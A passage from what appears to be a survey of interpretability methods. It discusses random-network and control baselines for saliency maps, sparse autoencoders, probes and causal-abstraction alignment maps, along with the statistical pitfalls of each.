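| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.303 | 0.102 | 0.584 |

Deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) hardly changed when measured by rank correlation, while DeepLIFT changed a great deal. However, deconvolution changed the most of the three when measured by SSIM. One of the paper's own new methods also had a rank correlation of about 1. The paper attributes this to matrices without negative weights, the condition in Sixt and colleagues' theorem, though it describes the mechanism as exploding gradients. *Playing the network backward* (2026) deliberately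 omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues.

Cosine similarity can also make a map appear to fail the test even though its most important regions have changed. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with its randomized version, but the two maps shared only 10.9% of their most important tenth of image patches, about the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps with only positive values can have high cosine similarity even when they are unrelated. If the values in two unrelated maps vary by about 20% around the same average, their cosine similarity is about 1 / (1 + 0.2²), or 0.96.

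*GeoXplain* (2026) extended the tests beyond photographs to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, and describes passing them as necessary but not sufficient for scientific validity. It repeated the full randomization with five sets of random weights, which guards against one unusual draw.

Five random networks are too few for a formal statistical claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating random networks as a null hypothesis and comparing the trained network's result with theirs. With *B* random networks, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*B* + 1). If training made no difference to how well a network's maps locate birds, the trained network would still have a one-in-six chance of beating all five random networks. With twenty random networks, that chance falls to just below 5%.

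*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which also explains a weather model, adds a comparison with the raw input. It measures how closely the trained model's map resembles the random model's map, and how closely each resembles the input. If all three look alike, the input's pattern is probably dominating the explanation, as in gradient times input. If the two maps resemble each other but not the input, the similarity more likely comes from the network's design or the explanation method.

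## Random baselines for sparse autoencoder features

Researchers have also run randomization tests on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which they use to break a network's activations into features that people can understand. One feature might be active whenever a text mentions economic development. If SAEs score as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones, a high score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

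### How an SAE works

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers, and a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. The hypothesis behind SAEs is that each concept has its own direction, meaning a fixed pattern across the list. The list can then represent far more concepts than it has numbers, provided that only a few are active at once.

An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its encoder calculates a strength *z* for each feature, which is usually zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction *d* and adds up the results:

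activation ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + a fixed vector

Suppose an activation is (3, 4), the fixed vector is zero, and the SAE's directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation with two features, as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or with one, as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, so it favours the single feature, whether or not (0.6, 0.8) corresponds to a concept.

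Researchers score SAEs in four main ways:

- Reconstruction. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with that of always predicting the average activation, like the score for natural language autoencoders. Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions instead.
- Auto-interpretability. A language model reads passages that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active. In *detection*, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it.
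- Sparse probing. Researchers find the feature whose activity differs most between texts with and without some concept, such as positive sentiment. They then measure how accurately that feature alone classifies new texts. Guessing scores 0.5.
- Causal editing. Researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still report that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

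Unlike recall, detection and fuzzing include examples where the feature is inactive, so they penalise descriptions that fit everything. Causal editing has a high baseline, since an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. Such an edit never changes the chosen fact but always preserves the others.

### SAEs on trained and random networks

In work presented at ICLR 2026, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of the models.

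| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing | Everything the model learned |
| Untrained | All the weights, as they were before training | The model's design |
| Re-randomized | All the weights | The mean and variance of each weight matrix |
| Re-randomized except embeddings | All the weights except those that turn tokens into numbers and back | The learned representation of each token |
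| Noise control | The input for each token, drawn afresh every time the token appears | The learned weights of the later layers |

The researchers scored 100 features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing. On the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. Detection gave similar results. On reconstruction, the random networks were generally closer to the trained network than to the control. On the smallest model, random networks had relatively low auto-interpretability scores, but the gap narrowed in larger models.

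If the claim is that an SAE has found what a network learned, the random networks are null systems and the auto-interpretability score is degenerate on the larger models. The score is not tautological, because the noise control fails it. But that control is easy to beat, since it lacks a consistent representation of each token, which even an untrained network has.

In the untrained version of the largest model, one feature was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about a tennis club, training equipment or Asics shoes. A language model can easily learn to predict where such a feature is active because it is consistent, even though it does not distinguish between the word's meanings.

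### Why random networks give interpretable features

Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and that random layers preserve this. Most words and concepts are absent from any given passage. Let *z* list the strengths of the few concepts present, and let a matrix *D* turn them into the network's input, so that *x* = *Dz*. A layer that multiplies this input by a random matrix *W* produces

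*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

Each concept's direction is now a column of *WD* instead of *D*, but *z* has not changed. An SAE trained on the output could therefore find features that match concepts in the text, even though the layer has learned nothing.

Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks that include them. SAEs needed far fewer active features to rebuild artificial sparse data than unstructured noise, but the difference was much smaller after the data had passed through a network. Random layers may therefore create some sparsity whatever the input. The experiments do not settle which effect matters more in Pythia.

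### Token entropy

Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates the networks. Let *π*(*v*) be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *v*. The feature's token entropy is

*H* = −Σ *π*(*v*) ln *π*(*v*)

A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

| Network | Token entropy | Auto-interpretability |
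|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Mostly low, even in later layers | High for single-token features, lower as entropy rises |
| Noise control | High throughout | Near chance |
| Trained | Rises in later layers | High for some features with high entropy |

Entropy would be a poor score by itself, because the noise control has some of the highest values. The trained network stands out for having features that are active on many different tokens and still fit a description. Even this combination is only indirect evidence of abstraction, because a feature that is active on every capitalised word would also have high entropy and a simple description.

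### Recovering known features

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so researchers also test SAEs on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. In the table, a true feature counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some SAE direction is above 0.8.

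| True features | Explained variance | Recovered by TopK | Recovered by BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally common | About 0.67 for the three designs in the last column | 99.9% | Almost none |
| Some far more common than others | 0.71 for all four | 43% | 7–9% |

The four designs differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features. TopK allows a fixed number for each activation. Korznikov and colleagues think this leaves less room for alternative solutions.

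When some features were far more common than others, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common ones. In this experiment, the most common 7–9% of features accounted for 50–59% of all activity, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

The true features in this experiment occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in real text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial data with related features and got a better result for sparse probing. When the SAEs should have learned at least some of the relevant features, the rank correlation between probing scores and the true quality of the SAEs' directions was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task. But when probing for single features with 16 SAE features per probe, almost every trained SAE scored above 0.99, although their average match with the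 true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin also included a positive control, an SAE built from the true features. This perfect SAE ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on spurious correlation removal, a test of how well deleting features removes a classifier's bias. A random baseline might not reveal this fault, because random SAEs can score low on a metric even when a perfect SAE's score is also too low.

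### SAEs with frozen random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the network. For tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues left the network alone and randomized part of the SAE:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder learns when each feature should be active.
- The frozen encoder responds to random patterns, and only the directions and the activation thresholds can be learned.
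- The soft-frozen decoder has directions that start at random and can move, but only while their cosine similarity with the starting point is at least 0.8. Its encoder learns normally.

In the paper's summary, these baselines score 0.87 on auto-interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They score 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, but the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, with about 160 active features.

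| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column, and choosing the best baseline for each metric favours the baselines. The researchers compared trained and frozen SAEs 30 times on each metric, across two designs and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so some of the differences that were not significant may also be real.

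In the audit, Chanin scored one SAE five times on the same layer of the same model, changing only the random seed. Scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 on sparse probing, or 0.016 on auto-interpretability, for the difference to be reliable. If Korznikov and colleagues' tests were similarly noisy, their 0.03 gap in probing could be due to chance, while their 0.03 gap in auto-interpretability is probably real but small. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and can detect differences of 0.004.

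Causal editing separates trained directions from fully random ones on this layer. The trained SAE scored 0.22 above the floor of 0.5, and the frozen decoder scored 0.05 above it. On the other two layers tested, one in Gemma and one in Meta's Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Those results are weak evidence that trained and random SAEs edit equally well, because an edit that did nothing would score about the same.

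#### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder produced the 0.73 on editing, and it is not a true null system. Let *r* be a feature's random starting direction and *u* any direction at right angles to it. The rule allows the feature to move to

*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*u*

Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and a random direction in that space is almost at right angles to any given concept. So *u* can point almost exactly at the concept, which gives *d* a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction.

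Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is practically no chance that any feature can align fully with a given concept. That is correct, but partial alignment may be enough for a good score. They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the largest possible similarity from about 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, so most of each score does not depend on the extra freedom that the looser limit allows.

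The encoder matters more than the decoder for auto-interpretability, which depends on when a feature is active, not on its direction. Both decoder baselines have normally trained encoders, so the frozen encoder is the stricter test. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, so a mean of 0.87 must come from an SAE with a trained encoder. That mean shows that features can be interpretable without well-chosen directions, but not that random activation patterns are just as interpretable.

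### Objections to random networks as a baseline

Heap and colleagues raise the objection that a random network still computes something, even if it only preserves the structure of its input, and that an SAE may describe this computation correctly. If the claim is only that the features describe the activations, a random network is not a null system, and its high scores may be correct. But researchers often use SAEs to find out what a model has learned, and a high score on a random network shows that the metric is inadequate for that purpose.

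Other researchers had already found differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that auto-interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer networks from random ones. That fits the larger gap in the smallest Pythia model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare as most words are, so preserving the input's sparsity may not produce them. A metric can therefore be informative on one kind of model and degenerate on another, so success on a chess model does not validate it for language models.

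The scoring method may also be partly responsible. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reported that SAE researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, had accepted the results but partly blamed the auto-interpretability pipeline. That pipeline cannot be the whole explanation, because a 2026 study that used a different pipeline and model also found high scores on a random network.

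### Similar averages, different features

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests whether the same features reappear when researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

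The share of stable features fell sharply in a GPT-2 with random weights, even though detection scores could still be high. Stability therefore distinguishes the random model from a trained one, which the average auto-interpretability score can fail to do.

However, a null system that ignored the network and always returned the same list of directions would be perfectly stable. Real features can also be unstable. When Gerasimov and colleagues planted 20 true features in a two-dimensional plane, SAEs found the plane but divided it up differently each time, so these features reappeared only about 25% of the time.

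Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of features, not only their directions. Li removed a feature from an image model, separately removed its closest match from another SAE, and checked whether both removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way. They did for 12% to 70% of matched pairs when both SAEs were trained normally, depending on the model and settings, and for none when the second SAE had frozen random directions.

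The null system's 0% pass rate is not very informative, because the system was almost certain to fail. Li's formula for the effect at the edited layer predicts nearly all the results, and it implies that two features can pass only if their directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.87. The best match among thousands of random directions falls far short of that. The pass rates for trained SAEs are more informative, because they show that many of the features have a reproducible effect.

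An easier check is to test each feature with the wrong description. *SAE-Audit* (2026) scored features on passages written to fit another feature's name. Random directions had an accuracy of 36–66%, compared with 2–4% for SAE features, because random directions are active on almost any text. Without this negative control, the random directions had looked as good as the SAE.

### How much the scores vary

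Auto-interpretability scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE. To see how much these choices matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, rescored the same features after changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation:

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

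Within-feature variance is how much a feature's score changes between conditions. A reliability of 1 means that changing the condition doesn't affect the score, and the researchers treat values below 0.5 as poor. The table gives results for Pythia 160M, then Apertus 8B.

| What changed | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
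| Model that writes the description | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Fuzzing, the main score that Heap and colleagues used, was unreliable under every change. A score can reasonably change with the texts, since a feature for computer code may hardly be active on Wikipedia, but scores also disagreed between two collections of general web text. For detection, the ten best features from two random draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, so using one draw to pick features for further study may be largely the same as picking them at random.

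Mean detection scores were much steadier, staying between 0.655 and 0.688 on Pythia across four collections of texts. Random errors in single scores largely cancel in an average over many features. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of 100 features has a standard error of about 0.02, so a true gap of 0.06 would usually be visible. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain why trained and random networks look so similar, unless the true gap is small.

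Comparing averages from different studies is riskier because their pipelines differ. Korznikov and colleagues' trained SAE scored 0.90 on auto-interpretability, while Chanin's scored 0.84 on the same layer of the same model. The partly random SAE that scored 0.87 would therefore seem to beat Chanin's trained one. To measure how much of a score comes from training, researchers need to run the random baseline themselves, with the same texts, prompts and scoring model.

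## Interpretations flexible enough to fit any network

Unlike sparse autoencoders, which are trained without specifying which concepts to find, a probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to read a chosen concept from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A probe that does well on new text may have learned the task itself, although researchers often conclude that the network represents the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if activations preserve the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

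### Random labels as a test of probes

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is the *control task*. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and give every occurrence of the word that tag. "Dog" might count as a past-tense verb wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these tags in training, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the gap between the two accuracies *selectivity*:

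selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows results for the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags, but the largest one scores almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar. On a second task, predicting which word in a sentence each word depends on, a probe with one large hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real answers and 93.0% on random ones.

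Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

In a control task, each word must keep the same random label wherever it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the task more loosely as assigning random labels to inputs. If each occurrence had its own random label, memorising labels would not help on new text, so every probe would score near chance and the control would not reveal which probes memorise.

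### Objections to control tasks

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike real language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best strategy for the control task is to memorise a tag for every known word and guess the most common tag for the rest. Using context also helps on the real task, so the gap in accuracy between the two tasks partly reflects a difference between the tasks themselves.

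*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random tags, was misleading. Its prompting-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, about 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. This made it the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other results suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this to the assumption that activations contain no information about random labels. That assumption is false because activations identify the word, and the word determines its label.

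*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to learn or describe the probe. A probe that memorises thousands of words requires many bits even if it is accurate. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require researchers to tune the size of the probe.

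Researchers still use control tasks and can adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better than this control, with an average AUROC lead of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

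A control task measures how much a probe can memorise, while a text-only baseline, such as the one for deception probes, measures how well the input text alone predicts the labels. Neither shows that the network *uses* the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a network encodes a property. That inference is reasonable only if no other property could produce the same labels.

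### Searching for truth without labels

Some probes use no labels. Burns and colleagues proposed one in 2023 for finding out what a language model takes to be true. For each yes-or-no question, they write one version with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". The probe gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

loss = (*p*_yes + *p*_no − 1)² + min(*p*_yes, *p*_no)²

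The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for contradictory answers. The second penalises low confidence, so a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25.

A probe that tracks the truth has a loss of zero, but Farquhar and colleagues proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that a probe can also reach zero by tracking any other property that a question either has or lacks. For example, a probe could output *p*_yes = 1 and *p*_no = 0 for questions that mention an animal, and the reverse for all others. Its loss would be (1 + 0 − 1)² + 0² = 0 for every question, although its outputs don't depend on which answer is correct. A low loss therefore doesn't show that a probe has found the truth.

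The proof assumes that the probe can express the property. A linear probe can find only properties that the activations encode linearly, which rules out many arbitrary ones. But a language model's activations encode much besides truth, such as a question's topic. Comparing the probe's answers with known ones would help identify what it found, but this requires the labels the method was designed to avoid.

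### Testing an algorithm by swapping hidden states

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. They change one of the algorithm's intermediate values and make what should be the same change inside the network. If both then give the same output, the algorithm has passed one test.

A common example is the *hierarchical equality task*, which takes four items and asks whether

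(*x*₁ = *x*₂) = (*x*₃ = *x*₄)

The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the two results. Researchers test it by replacing one intermediate result from a base input with the corresponding result from a source input.

| | Items | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A, A, B, C | Yes | No | False |
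| Source | D, E, F, F | No | Yes | False |
| Base with the source's first result | | No | No | True |

Both inputs give "false" by themselves, so the predicted "true" cannot come from simply copying the source's answer.

To make the same change in a network, researchers need to know where it stores the first result. Suppose *L* is 1 if the first pair matches and −1 if not, and *R* is defined the same way for the second pair. One layer has two units, which store *L* + *R* and *L* − *R*. Later layers output "true" if the first unit is further from zero than the second. The base's hidden state is (0, 2) and the source's is (0, −2). Swapping either unit alone leaves the output at "false", because neither unit stores *L* by itself.

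An *alignment map* translates the hidden state into the algorithm's variables. Here it takes half the sum and half the difference of the two units, which gives (1, −1) for the base and (−1, 1) for the source. Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives (−1, −1), which translates back to the hidden state (−2, 0). The network then outputs "true", as predicted.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. With a real network, nobody knows the right map in advance. Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search keeps the network's weights fixed and trains the map so that swaps give the outputs the algorithm predicts. Researchers then measure IIA on new swaps. A high score could therefore come from the network's structure or from what the map learned in training.

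### Why an unrestricted map always fits

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm that solve the same task.

| Assumption | When it holds or might fail |
|---|---|
| Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended | Holds for text and digital images, but not for inputs that vary continuously |
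| Different inputs always give different hidden states, at every layer | Holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights; other networks can merge inputs |
| At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible answer, without a tie | Might fail for language models that cannot produce certain tokens |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | Might fail for very small networks |
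| The network solves the task | Fails for untrained networks |

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. Since every input has its own hidden state, the map can translate each state into a list that repeats the input's serial number. Suppose the base in the equality task is input 17 and the source is input 42. The map translates their hidden states into (17, 17) and (42, 42), where the first position stands for *L*. Replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (42, 17), a combination that no ordinary input produces.

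The map must translate (42, 17) back into a hidden state. The algorithm predicts "true" for this swap, so the map can use any hidden state from which the network outputs "true". The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. Because the network is continuous, small enough changes to that state leave the output the same, so there is a whole region of suitable states. The possible swaps can be listed, and no list can include every state in a continuous region, so each swap can have its own state and the map remains invertible. Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer.

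The map then carries out the whole algorithm, and the network only has to turn a hidden state into an answer. For networks that meet the assumptions, the best achievable IIA is tautological because it is 100% whichever of the possible algorithms the network runs, even if it runs none of them.

The argument assumes that activations have unlimited precision, which no computer has. This probably matters little in practice, because even 16 units with 32 bits each can take 2⁵¹² combinations of values, far more than any experiment could use.

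### Experiments on random networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that training will find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual units to variables. Linear maps could rotate or reflect the hidden state before the swap. Non-linear maps were invertible neural networks.

The network trained on the equality task had three layers of 16 units and was over 99% accurate. With linear maps, IIA for the two-pair algorithm fell sharply at the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores the separate results there. With non-linear maps, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. Where the network appeared to store these results therefore depended on the choice of map.

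They also tried networks with random weights, the same null system used in weight-randomization tests of saliency maps. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% on the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. This was the best of five runs, so a typical run may have scored lower.

The results for language models were more extreme. In the *indirect object identification* task, a model reads a short text about two people. One example introduces Juana and Kristi, who find a mango, and breaks off after "Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm chooses the name based on the order in which the names appear. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, yet non-linear maps gave perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. The trained 31-million and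 70-million models scored lower than their random versions.

The theorem does not predict these results, because random networks break its fifth assumption. The results are still possible because IIA measures only runs with a swap. A swap usually creates a new hidden state, and the map can place that state where the network will output the predicted name. A random network therefore doesn't have to solve the task, as long as some hidden states lead to each name.

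Replacing an input's hidden state with itself would expose this. An invertible map then returns the original state, and the random network fails as usual. Sutter and colleagues make a similar comparison by reporting each network's accuracy without swaps. This identifies networks that cannot do the task, but it does not detect when the wrong algorithm is attributed to a network that can.

When the researchers checked five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they failed to find a perfect alignment for one, even with a complex map. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

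### New names and simpler maps

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that a lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting, and that a map that only memorises should fail on new data. The results for a third equality algorithm, which stores a copy of *x*₁ and does everything else in one step, support this. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, but IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues found that a non-linear map could memorise 1,000 training swaps, getting over 99% of them right, but when trained on 1.28 million it got no more than 55% right even on the training data.

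Testing on ordinary new data may not expose memorisation. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When the researchers used different names for training and testing, even a complex map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, non-linear maps still gave perfect IIA, and linear maps did reasonably well. The map for the random network had apparently depended on particular names, much as a probe can memorise particular words.

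This test separates a trained network from a random one, but it doesn't show that the proposed algorithm is right. To show that, researchers would also need to try wrong algorithms on the trained network and check that those algorithms fail on new names.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. The lookup-table construction then fails, because a linear map cannot send each swap to its own separate destination. The results for Pythia also look more sensible with linear maps. During training, IIA rose roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end. But IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so a linear map may also learn part of the task.

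Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store each variable along straight directions. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence against this, including studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A linear map might still capture the circle, which lies in a plane, by swapping two coordinates together. If a network stores a variable in a more complicated way, a linear map will miss it, and a map flexible enough to find it may also find variables that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to resolve it. They recommend linear maps when researchers have reason to expect linear storage.

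### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026), which has some of the same authors, showed that linear maps can also give spurious high scores. It begins with a thought experiment about a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. The experiment adds a unit that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1). The unit has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one, and gender cannot affect its choice of verb.

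A map can still make gender appear to affect the verb. Suppose the model writes "are" when its hidden state is positive along the direction that encodes grammatical number, and "is" when it is negative. The map picks out the diagonal halfway between that direction and the inert gender unit. A swap then moves the base along the diagonal until it matches the source's position, which here means adding 1 to both the number and gender values.

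| | Gender unit | Number direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −1 | −0.5 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 1 | −0.5 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 0.5 | are |

The two sentences differ only in gender, but the swap turns part of that difference into a change in number. The experiment would seem to show that feminine subjects take plural verbs. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a result a *parasite feature*, which combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output.

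A rotation is enough in this example, but other linear maps have more freedom. With a linear map, swapping one coordinate gives

new state = base + [*r* · (source − base)] *w*

where *r* is the direction the map reads and *w* is the direction it writes to. A rotation forces *r* and *w* to be the same. A general linear map can read gender and write mostly to number, and it can amplify a small difference until it changes the verb.

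Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists if the inputs form two sufficiently compact and separate groups along one direction and a second direction steers the output. Rotations cannot amplify, so for them the groups must also be far apart compared with the distance the state has to move. The proofs also require that the network already agree with the algorithm when nothing is swapped, a condition the paper does not list. The gender example does not meet this condition, because a swap between two feminine subjects leaves the verb at "is" while the false algorithm predicts "are". The theorem therefore does not strictly cover that example.

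#### Gender and verbs in real models

The gender experiment avoids this problem by requiring swaps between subjects of the same gender to change nothing. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained maps on 400 sentence pairs and tested them on 50 new ones. One kind of map was a rotation, and the other added a small linear step that could stretch two coordinates of the rotated state. On Pythia 1B, the added step clearly strengthened the false link between gender and verbs.

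The paper also gives results for two other models. Its scores are logarithmic, so the table converts them into the factor by which a swap multiplied the odds in favour of the intended verb. Each figure is from the best layer for that kind of map.

| Model | Rotation | Rotation with the linear step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 13 | 12 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 8 | 17 |

Rotations did as well as the more flexible maps on GPT-2 Medium. One explanation mentioned in the paper is that rotations found parasites there too.

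A further experiment shows that testing a map on new words is not enough. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The researchers trained a map to make entertainment nouns produce "positive" and food nouns produce "negative", regardless of the adjectives. With nouns and adjectives absent from the map's training, swapping the type of noun still made the intended answer about 37 times more likely relative to the other one. This map exploits a real difference between food and entertainment words, which carries over to new examples, whereas the map that failed the new-names test relied on memorisation.

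#### Carrying the one

The addition experiment is more worrying because its algorithm is plausible, whereas nobody would seriously propose that gender determines the number of a verb. To add 27 and 64, a person adds 7 and 4, carries the one and gets 91. A model might have a variable that records whether to carry. If it does, replacing that variable's value with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

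Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right. Rotations had failed to find the carry variable in an earlier benchmark, but the slightly more flexible maps seemed to find it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues then trained the same kind of map to change the answer by other amounts. When the amount was 3, for example, removing the carry was supposed to turn 91 into 88, which makes no sense as arithmetic. For every amount from 1 to 9, the swaps gave the intended answer at least 96.6% of the time.

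Testing the method with absurd algorithms is a negative control, like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. If the method also succeeds with those, its success with the sensible algorithm is hardly evidence that the model implements it.

The researchers also deleted the two dimensions the map had found. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, whereas deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that the model barely needs the map's two dimensions for addition. The drop is slightly larger than random deletions usually cause, and models can compensate for missing parts.

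A third check moves the hidden state to many points in the two dimensions and records the output at each. For a genuine feature, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, which determines the verb form, each ordinary input already lies in a region that produces its own answer. For the carry feature, all the ordinary inputs lay in a central region where moving the hidden state did not change the output. Inputs with a carry were separated from those without along one direction, but the answer changed along the direction at right angles to it.

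These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. Sutter, Yao and colleagues note that the model could store one in a non-linear form that their maps cannot find.

### Are these swaps illusions?

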